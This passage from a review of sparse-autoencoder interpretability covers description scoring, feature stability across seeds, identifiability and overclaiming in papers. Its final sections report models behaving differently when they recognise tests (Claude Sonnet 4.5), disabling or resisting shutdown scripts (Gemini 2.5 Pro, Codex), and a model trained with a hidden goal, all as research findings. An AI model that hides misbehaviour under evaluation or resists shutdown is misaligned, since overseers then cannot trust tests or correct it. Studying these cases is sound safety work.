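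The researchers listed the ten sentences that most activated a neuron or a random direction, and had two people look for a pattern in each list. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the lists from neurons, 82% of the lists from random directions and 14% of the lists of random sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four data sets. Random directions produced convincing patterns about as often as neurons did, so a convincing pattern was no evidence that a neuron was special.

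They suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together and sentences from different collections in separate regions. If so, the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close to each other and therefore similar, but which sentences these are depends on the collection.

The sixteen objects can produce the same illusion. Among tiny objects, the neuron that outputs *c* + *s* is highest for red ones, so it looks like a colour unit. Among blue objects, it is highest for large ones, so it looks like a size unit. Each name predicts the neuron's output perfectly within its own group. Readout D has a related problem: "reddish" and "large" predict it equally well until someone tests a small red object. In both cases, new examples from the same narrow collection don't reveal the problem, even if the describing model has never seen them.

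The choice of examples within one collection also matters. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations were more specific but missed many weaker activations. Descriptions based on samples from the whole range of activation strengths covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

Scores for single features can also change when researchers merely draw new examples, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

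$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

For detection on Pythia-160M, this was 0.82 when they reworded the descriptions but only 0.18 when they drew new activating examples. With three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. (The ICC is also low if the features are all about equally describable, so it doesn't by itself show that individual scores vary wildly.)

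Averages were steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia-160M staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections. But the type of SAE explained at most 11% of the variation in scores, less than the text collection, the draw, the describing model and the wording explained together. A small difference in scores between SAEs from two papers could therefore come entirely from how the researchers scored them.

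### How the scores rank against other measures

Mencattini and colleagues checked nine measures of polysemanticity from SAEBench, a public benchmark, against a rule: if one SAE has both a lower rate and a lower distortion than another, it should not count as less polysemantic. On Top-K SAEs, automated interpretation usually broke this rule and came last, although it was the most expensive of the nine. The next worst measure broke the rule in 76% of pairs, three others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a measure of feature splitting did slightly better, at 44%.

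They conclude that automated interpretation may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity. But a difference in dictionary size could also explain its poor result. If two Top-K SAEs have the same number of active features, they have the same rate, but the larger one will usually reconstruct better. It may also have purer features, because it has room for concepts that the smaller one must combine or leave out. A measure that correctly rated the larger SAE as purer would then break the rule. SAEBench includes Gemma SAEs of different sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and Paulo and colleagues found that larger SAEs get better description scores. The ranking is therefore a reason not to treat automated interpretation as a purity score, but it isn't strong evidence that its scores fall as purity rises.

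### What the scores are good for, and how to improve them

A description that predicts new cases is still evidence about a feature's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted texts that activated the features. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. SAE features also scored well above ordinary neurons, even when the researchers made the neurons sparser by keeping only the most active ones. These results suggest that the scores measure more than the describing model's fluency.

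Low scores are harder to interpret. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, points out that the usual procedure doesn't separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the feature. An interpretable feature can score badly because the model described it poorly, which is a reason to use tests that don't need a description.

A feature may also be easier to describe by its effects. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation but had a detection score of only 0.6. They therefore proposed intervention scoring, which measures how much more probable a language model rates a description when given text generated with the feature changed. Features from trained SAEs scored clearly better than features from random SAEs. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation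 with fuzzing scores, so the two tests give high scores to partly different features.

Testing a unit's effects matters because a description of when it is active often reveals little about what it does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested neuron descriptions written by GPT-4 against both the neurons' activity and their effects. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little causal influence related to the described concept. Conversely, Zhang and Wang found two features that have similar effects but would get different descriptions, because one was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". When the researchers added each feature's direction on prompts that activated neither, both made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount.

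Researchers can also take more routine steps, such as testing descriptions on several text collections, including weak activations, drawing the examples more than once and reporting results for dominant features separately. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check and a list of settings that every paper should report. Random baselines can show whether a score depends on training, though randomising the network and randomising the SAE test different things.

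Some newer measures do pass one such check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scores SAEs on CLIP using pictures with labelled concepts. Its scores for how well features match the labels drop sharply, one of them almost to zero, when an untrained SAE or random activations replace the trained SAE. A similar test on text, with labels for both Socrates and Los Angeles, could show directly that a feature responds to both concepts. But somebody has to choose and label the concepts beforehand, which unsupervised concept discovery was supposed to avoid.

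## Do repeated runs find the same features, and are those the true ones?

An SAE starts training from random weights, so even a good description of a feature covers only one unit from one run. Training again on the same activations with a different seed may not produce that unit. Even if every run produces it, the reason may be the training method rather than the network.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the factors

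Researchers use "identifiable" for two different guarantees, which *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) names separately. A method is statistically identifiable if independent runs produce the same representation, and structurally identifiable if that representation matches the unobserved factors behind the data. Both definitions allow specified differences, such as in the order of the units.

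We can test whether repeated runs find the same features by training twice, but testing whether those features are the true ones requires knowing the true factors. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls agreement between runs a prerequisite for finding the true features. If two runs both learn directions within a distance ε of the true ones, their directions are within 2ε of each other. So if the two runs differ by more than 2ε, at least one of them is more than ε from the true directions.

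Runs can agree without finding the true features, though, as principal components show. In the orchard, let redness and size each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A linear autoencoder with two units can reconstruct both perfectly from any invertible mixture, so different runs can end with different units. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes an older remedy, nested dropout, which often removes the later units during training, so that the first unit has to reconstruct as much as possible alone. A first unit along redness leaves an error of 1, the variance of size, while one halfway between redness and size leaves only 0.2. Every successful run therefore returns the same two units, the first principal component and a second perpendicular to it, but each unit's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with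 either factor.

The difference between finding the same features and finding the true ones is easy to miss in independent component analysis. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues point out that most of its theorems assume that independent sources generated the data. Under that assumption, runs that agree have also found the sources.

### How many features survive a change of seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed.

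An SAE's features have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match the features of one SAE to those of the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, and ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

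Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each run appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the researchers added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, but it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If "red" and "large" have perpendicular directions, a feature for "red" has a similarity of 0.71 with an even mixture of the two, so they could pass the test as the same feature. Some of the shared features could therefore be pure in one run and mixed in the other.

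Other researchers report more agreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared only their decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) obtained an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features and argue that high consistency is achievable. But the average could be 0.80 even if a large minority of features were not shared, for example if 70% matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.40.

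Feature stability depends heavily on the SAE's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active per token, 56% when 128 were active, and almost none when 256 were active. In the same study, statistics from a single run predicted which features were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, so researchers may not always have to train many SAEs to find the unstable ones.

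The features that change between runs tend to matter less. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features, reconstruction quality hardly fell, even though they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features also mention a "substring" more often, in 38.9% of cases compared with 11.3% for stable features. But a single run can miss features that are easy to describe. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 on the detection test, but the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.1.

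Agreement between runs also distinguished a trained network from a random one better than description scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions could still score well, but the share of features that were stable across runs fell sharply.

### Similar performance and more data

Two SAEs can perform equally well with different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared them with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference even with the smaller amounts, but the features differed. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's test was 2.2% at 5 million vectors, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

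This experiment varied the amount of data rather than the seed. In two of the three example pairs in the paper, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, the overlap between runs with different seeds could be even lower.

More data can lead repeated runs to the same features, but only if other conditions also hold. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge if, among other things, the loss has a single best solution (ignoring the order of the features) and training reaches it. If two different dictionaries tie for the lowest loss, extra data doesn't determine which one a run learns. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to ten billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

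### Stable subspaces

Runs that find different individual features may still find features that span nearly the same space. For each run, Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions along which the unstable features vary. One run's directions described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as its own.

They reproduced the effect with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The runs recovered roughly the same plane but with different axes. Something similar could happen to a concept like hue, which needs two dimensions and has no natural pair of axes.

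The evidence from GPT-2 is less specific than the evidence from the plane. The unstable features in GPT-2 effectively fill about 60% of the available dimensions, and a subspace that large would also capture much of a random direction. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

### When a sparse code is unique

The plane causes trouble because any three directions in it are linearly dependent: one is a weighted sum of the other two. For a dictionary *D* whose columns are the feature directions, the spark is the size of the smallest dependent set:

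$$\operatorname{spark}(D) = \min\{\|z\|_0 : Dz = 0,\ z \neq 0\},$$

where $\|z\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of *z*. If at most *m* features are active at once, each activation vector has only one code provided that

$$\operatorname{spark}(D) > 2m.$$

This expresses the independence condition from the earlier theorem on sparse features as a single number. As in that theorem, if the same activations had two different codes, some set of at most 2*m* directions would be dependent, which the condition rules out.

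The two-neuron layer gives an example that fails. Take the colour direction (1, 1), the size direction (1, −1) and a third direction (1, 0). No two of them are parallel, but the first two add up to twice the third, so the spark is 3. With one active feature the condition holds, since 3 > 2. With two it requires a spark above 4. An object of colour 3 and size 4 then has two codes:

$$(7, -1) = 3\,(1, 1) + 4\,(1, -1) = 1\,(1, -1) + 6\,(1, 0).$$

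Both are exact and use two features in positive amounts. One run could use colour and size, and another size and the third direction, although their dictionaries are identical.

Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen more generally, and found a similar gap in practice. For pairs of Top-K SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81. But the overlap in active features (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) was only 0.40. With 40 features active per token in each run, the two runs share about 23.

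The condition guarantees unique codes only for a fixed dictionary. For the dictionary to be unique, the data must also contain enough different combinations of features.

### Why trained SAEs may miss the conditions

Spark treats dependence as all or nothing. Two directions one degree apart count as independent, but even a small reconstruction error can hide the difference between them. Real SAEs always leave some error, so theorists prefer conditions with a margin. One of these limits the largest cosine similarity μ, ignoring sign, between any two directions:

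$$\mu < \frac{1}{2m - 1}.$$

With 50 active features, μ must be below about 0.01. Even random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically overlap more than that, so a dictionary many times larger than the layer can't keep every pair of directions below this limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it shows how strict simple guarantees are.

SAE dictionaries also often contain nearly opposite directions. If two opposite features are equally active, they cancel, and the activations look as if neither were present. *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs in its counterexamples. Its proof that SAEs recover the true features applies to the extreme case in which two features are almost never active together, but hundreds can be active on one token in a large SAE.

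Training can also get stuck. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) describe an SAE with two units and two concepts in which one unit responds to both concepts and the other never activates. The SAE reconstructs each concept as an equal mix of the two, and adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't help. In other cases, they find dictionaries that reconstruct almost perfectly even though none of their features matches a true one.

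Even an optimal dictionary can be misleading. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that in an optimal dictionary no feature is active only while another is active. Suppose a network has one direction for text in base64, which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and adds a second, perpendicular direction when the characters are digits. If both directions have length 1, a dictionary that uses these directions as its features needs a total activation of 2 for base64 digits. A dictionary with a separate feature for "base64 digits", pointing along the sum of the two directions, needs only √2 (about 1.41) and reconstructs the activations equally well. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the separate feature. Every successful run would find it, just as every run of nested dropout found the mixture of redness and size, but this agreement would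 not show that the network lacks a general direction for base64.

### Methods that make runs agree more often

The simplest remedy is to use a different type of SAE. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 11.8% of features were unstable in a Top-K SAE that explained 90.2% of the variance. In a JumpReLU SAE, which learns an activation threshold for each feature, 3.8% of features were unstable at the same explained variance. Standard ReLU SAEs had less than 1% unstable features but explained only 83 to 86% of the variance.

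Nelson and colleagues changed the Top-K SAE in three stages. First, they allowed negative activations, so that one feature can replace two that point in opposite directions. Then they added a penalty that keeps the directions of jointly active features close to perpendicular. Finally, they replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its code over several steps. The table gives their results for artificial data with known features and for Pythia-160M.

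| Data | SAE | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Top-K | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.447 |
| Artificial | All three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Pythia | Top-K | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Pythia | Negative activations | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Pythia | Negative activations and penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Pythia | All three changes | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

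The near-perfect result on artificial data is partly due to how the researchers generated the data. The true features took both positive and negative values, which put the ordinary Top-K SAE at a disadvantage. On Pythia, the first change alone produced the most agreement, and the full method did slightly worse than Top-K on both measures of agreement in the table. The researchers claim lower reconstruction error and improved stability in the abstract, but no version improved all three columns on either Pythia or the image model DINOv2.

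Ordered SAEs extend nested dropout to large dictionaries by training the first few features to reconstruct as much as possible without the later ones. In an artificial test by Wang and colleagues, ordering raised the similarity between runs from 0.57 to 0.66 and the similarity to the true features from 0.48 to 0.81. The ordinary SAEs were more similar to each other than to the true features. Ordering reversed this, which is possible because two runs can differ from the true features in different directions. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor substitute for measuring recovery when the true features are known.

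On Gemma-2-2B the benefit was smaller. Roughly the first thousand of 4,096 features were more stable than in a comparable SAE with nested groups of features, but average stability across all features was lower. The theorem behind the method doesn't imply higher similarity. It assumes a dictionary that is already unique up to order and fixes that order, but the matching step ignores order. Any gain in similarity must therefore come from how ordering affects training.

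Other remedies use extra information about the activations or the features. Cui and colleagues give less weight in the reconstruction loss to neurons that mix many concepts. They report more monosemantic and interpretable features, but this does not by itself show that repeated runs find the same features. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which removes some of the ambiguity by tying some of the learned features to known directions that someone must supply. They report much better recovery on artificial data and real activations.

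Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the features of several runs, remove near-duplicates and build a new SAE from those that reappear most often. After a little more training, the new SAE explains almost as much variance as an ordinary one and has fewer unstable features. Some of this gain in stability is expected, because they selected the features for stability.

### Is a stable feature a monosemantic one?

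*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between stability and monosemanticity across 40 combinations of data set, model and SAE type. Stability here measures how nearly a single trained SAE satisfies the limit on μ given above, not how well repeated runs agree. A score of 0.9 means that the limit holds after excluding the 10% of feature pairs that overlap most and the 10% of inputs with the most active features.

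To measure monosemanticity, they sampled ten features from each place in a network where they had trained an SAE and looked at up to ten inputs that activated each feature. A feature's score was the largest share of those inputs that fitted a single pattern. A language model judged the text features, with some manual checking, and people judged the image features. The correlation was positive in all eight combinations of model and data set, ranging from 0.37 to 0.93.

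This is good evidence that the two scores tend to rise together across SAEs, though a rank correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained (0.71² ≈ 0.50). A correlation between averages also doesn't show that the more distinguishable features *within* an SAE are the purer ones. Sparsity could raise both scores. With fewer active features, the limit on μ is looser, so the same directions get a higher stability score. Sparser SAEs can also look purer, as the SAEs on CLIP did when only one unit was active per image.

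Features can be distinguishable without being monosemantic. The neurons of Readout A have perpendicular directions, so they satisfy the limit, but each mixes colour and size. Hu and colleagues accept that distinguishable features need not match human categories, and call distinguishability necessary but not sufficient for monosemanticity. Whether it is necessary depends on how monosemanticity is defined. If a dictionary contains two copies of a feature for "red", each copy responds only to red, but the activations don't determine which copy should be active.

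Monosemanticity doesn't guarantee agreement between runs either. One run might split "red" into small red objects and large red objects, and another into red fruit and red cars. Every feature could respond to a single recognisable concept, and the two dictionaries would still share no feature for red things.

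## What concept-discovery papers claim and what their evidence supports

A paper that reports a feature for "red" might mean that the feature predicts red, that it controls red, or that every training run finds it. The wording often leaves this open. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues tried to measure how often papers use words that suggest more than their methods can show. They graded both with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts causal questions into three levels:

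- Association: do two things occur together? For example, is a feature usually active on positive texts?
- Intervention: does changing one thing change another? Does raising the feature make the model's texts more positive?
- Counterfactual: what would have happened in one particular case? If the model wrote a gloomy ending to this story, would it have written a cheerful one with the feature raised?

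Evidence at one level isn't enough to answer questions at a higher one. Counterfactuals are hard in medicine because nobody can rerun a patient's life. Counterfactuals about single activations are easier because researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. Counterfactuals about a concept are still hard, because researchers have to decide which activations make up the concept and which should stay fixed.

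### A survey of 186 claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues collected 186 claims about the insides of models from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording.

| Level | Methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Training a probe, listing the texts that activate a feature | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Steering, removing a component, copying activations between runs | "causally affects", "mediates" |
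| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "the circuit" |

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) were worded at a higher level than the method supported. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. Concluding from a trained probe that the model "encodes" a concept is a typical two-level gap. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and in the rest of the papers (52.9%).

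Claude Opus 4.5 did the main grading with some human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus again, then repeated it. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording, which was below the threshold of 0.6 the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across models. Opus found a gap in only 41.9% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt. The confidence interval accounts only for which papers were in the sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

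Convention may also explain some of the gap. Many papers use "encodes" to mean "is decodable from", and "the circuit" may just mean the circuit that was found. When the researchers excused the 12 claims whose gap came only from such wording, the share fell to 47.0%. They also graded "may encode" as if it were "encodes". They warn against citing the survey as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

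The survey is inconsistent about what these words mean. Its grading rules treat "encodes" as counterfactual, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. A probing paper that followed the checklist would therefore be graded as having a two-level gap between its claim and its evidence. The rules also count "the circuit" as counterfactual because it suggests uniqueness, although the paper elsewhere treats uniqueness as a separate problem from the three levels. So the exact percentage means little, but the survey shows that a paper's verbs don't reliably indicate what it found.

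### One feature, five sentences

Suppose researchers train an SAE on a language model and find a feature that is active on 90 of 100 positive film reviews and 10 of 100 negative ones. They call it "the sentiment feature". That name could mean at least five things, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the feature *predicts* sentiment. Showing this requires labelled reviews that weren't used to find the feature. If the pattern holds, guessing "positive" whenever the feature is active will be right 90% of the time. If accuracy drops to 50% on reviews of phones, the claim is false for reviews in general, though it may still hold for films. Correct predictions are also weak evidence of what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with nontrivial accuracy, using activations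 from a BERT model with random weights.

They might mean that the feature responds only to sentiment. Testing this requires texts in which sentiment stays the same while other properties vary. For example, positive reviews may contain more exclamation marks. If the feature is active on 60 of 100 neutral texts with exclamation marks and 5 of 100 without them, it doesn't respond only to sentiment. Nobody can vary every other property, so a paper should list the ones it varied. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that a label describes a feature together with the texts used for comparison, because other labels may fit those texts equally well, as with Readout D.

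In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (presumably the positive and negative sides of each neuron) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. The estimate is striking because earlier work often found neurons with unrelated triggers. But a pole with offshoots doesn't respond to only one thing. Zvi welcomes the work in *I Can See Everything* (2026) but points out that it doesn't show a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90% interpretable neurons.

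A third possibility is that the feature *changes* sentiment and nothing else. To test this, the researchers have to steer with the feature at several strengths and rate the generated texts for sentiment and other properties. The claim fails if sentiment doesn't change, or if the texts also become shorter or more formal. The steering experiments showed that such side effects are common. Even a clean result would show only that people can control sentiment through this feature, not that the model normally uses it that way. To test that, the researchers could remove the feature on ordinary prompts. If the model then handles sentiment worse, it was using the feature, but if nothing changes, the result is ambiguous because another part of the network may have taken over.

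Calling a feature "the" sentiment feature also suggests that it is the only one. Another feature that does the job equally well but has a clearly different direction, from the same dictionary or another training run, would refute this. Failing to find one doesn't prove uniqueness, which requires either a theorem whose conditions hold for this network or a search through every alternative, possible only in tiny networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports such a search on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that each did this perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit. Large models may behave differently, but the claim that the problem disappears at scale needs justification.

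Finally, the researchers might mean that the feature tracks what *people* mean by sentiment. To show this, they need human judgments. For example, readers could rate the sentiment of new texts, and the feature's activation should rise with their ratings. Sarcasm and negation are good tests. If the feature is active on "Great, another delay" but not on "not bad at all", it probably tracks positive words rather than sentiment. The ratings also depend on who the readers are. A financial analyst might call "losses were smaller than expected" positive, while a film critic might see no sentiment in it.

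### Different uses need different guarantees

Few uses require all five claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues match the guarantee to the task, with recovery up to a linear map for classification, up to blocks for steering, and element by element for editing.

A small example shows why steering needs more than classification. Suppose two neurons store a text's sentiment *s* along the direction (1, 0) and its formality *f* along (1, 1). The activation vector is then

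$$s\,(1, 0) + f\,(1, 1) = (s + f,\ f).$$

The first activation minus the second is *s*, so a linear classifier can read sentiment with the weights (1, −1). It can learn these weights from sentiment labels alone. But adding (1, −1) to the activations gives (*s* + *f* + 1, *f* − 1), which raises sentiment by 2 and lowers formality by 1. The direction that changes only sentiment is (1, 0), and finding it requires some knowledge or assumption about formality.

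For steering, it may not matter if several related concepts stay mixed. Someone who wants more cheerful text may not care whether it becomes more positive or more enthusiastic, as long as the topic stays the same. Editing requires finer separation. If someone wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome but leave the Louvre in Paris, a subspace for "Paris landmarks" is too coarse.

Matching the guarantee to the task avoids requiring more than the task needs, but a guarantee that a feature can be recovered doesn't show that the model uses it. Two features could both be unique up to order and scale while only one affects the output. Claims about steering and editing therefore still need to be tested with interventions.

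### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as an estimate from limited data. Researchers would first choose which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how to measure errors. If *a*(*q*) is the network's actual answer to a question *q*, and $\hat a_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation *e* predicts, the explanation's expected error is

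$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(a(q), \hat a_e(q))\big],$$

where μ says how often each question comes up and *D* measures the difference between the answers.

Suppose researchers want to predict how much a text's rating will rise if someone sets the sentiment feature to 5 on a given prompt. If their explanation is that each unit of activation adds 0.2 points, the predicted rise is 1 point. If the actual rise is 0.6, the squared error is 0.16. The average squared error over many prompts shows how well the explanation works. If even the best explanation considered has a large average error, the researchers need to consider other kinds of explanation.

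Several explanations can also predict a feature's activation equally well. In a set of film reviews, "this feature tracks praise" and "this feature tracks recommendations" might do so. The proposal is to report both. A review that calls a film a masterpiece but tells parents to keep their children away could distinguish them. More reviews of the usual kind wouldn't, and neither would asking fewer questions if both explanations already yield correct answers to all of them.

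The proposal also calls for error estimates, such as across seeds and data sets, and for comparisons with networks or data that lack the supposed mechanism, such as random networks or data with shuffled labels. These checks can take little compute. If the real feature outscores its counterparts in all 20 randomised versions, the *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That would be evidence that the score isn't an artefact of the procedure, but not that the feature is pure, unique or meaningful to anyone.

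Under the framework, researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, as long as they disclosed the choice. Reporting every tied explanation can also become impractical, since the tiny network above had 45,543 valid interpretations of its circuits. For a large model, researchers could realistically report what the known alternatives have in common and which ones they haven't ruled out. The framework excludes exploratory work and studies of what people understand, so it can't be used to determine whether a feature matches what people mean by sentiment.

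### The pragmatic case

Perhaps researchers should worry less about recovering the true variables. Méloux and colleagues themselves mention the view that several incompatible explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes the fullest case for judging methods by their results.

One research team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how well sparse features reconstructed activations. They now consider this a mistake. They could reduce the reconstruction error, but didn't know how small it had to be or what a given reduction would let anyone do. They learned more from concrete tasks. They had expected probes built on a few SAE features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs were useful for discovering things nobody had thought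 to look for, such as features for whether a model knows about a person or place.

The main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. The researchers understood only a small part of the model's internals, but they could repair a test that had stopped working.

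On this view, a good task is one where success would change your mind about whether you had made progress. The task can still be about understanding. In one experiment, for example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind also recommends trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they clarified that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

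The pragmatic case is strong partly because researchers may never completely understand neural networks. Google DeepMind suspects that networks combine some clear structure with many messy rules of thumb. If so, waiting to identify every variable could mean going without useful tools indefinitely.

### When conditions change

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply again that success with a method that lacks a guarantee may not carry over to new conditions. They cite the same disappointing SAE probe results, but attribute them to training data that didn't determine which features would keep working elsewhere. In a related argument, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) says that someone who knows why a software fix works has a better chance of foreseeing when it will break than someone who switched settings until the software worked.

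Google DeepMind accepts part of this. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could pass a benchmark and miss real deception, so the team recommends testing on different data and replacing tasks that stop measuring progress toward the real goal. Their shutdown example also shows the danger, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified instruction.

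But it isn't clear that identifying Gemini's internal variables would have predicted what Codex models do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts failures. One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because it would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could invalidate the explanation.

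The reply is most convincing where people can't test a method under the conditions they care about. A company that filters spam can check its filter every week and replace it when it fails, so it has little need for unique features. Such checks are impossible on a future model and difficult on one that hides its behaviour. Knowing why a method works is more valuable in those cases, but an identifiability theorem explains only part of why, and only if its assumptions still hold.

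Pragmatists also need some of the five claims, though not all. For the 8% to reflect how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, the vector must have changed only that suspicion. If the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, the steering could have caused some of the misalignment it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind raises this possibility and doubts that it happened, but ruling it out requires evidence about side effects, not evidence that the vector is unique.
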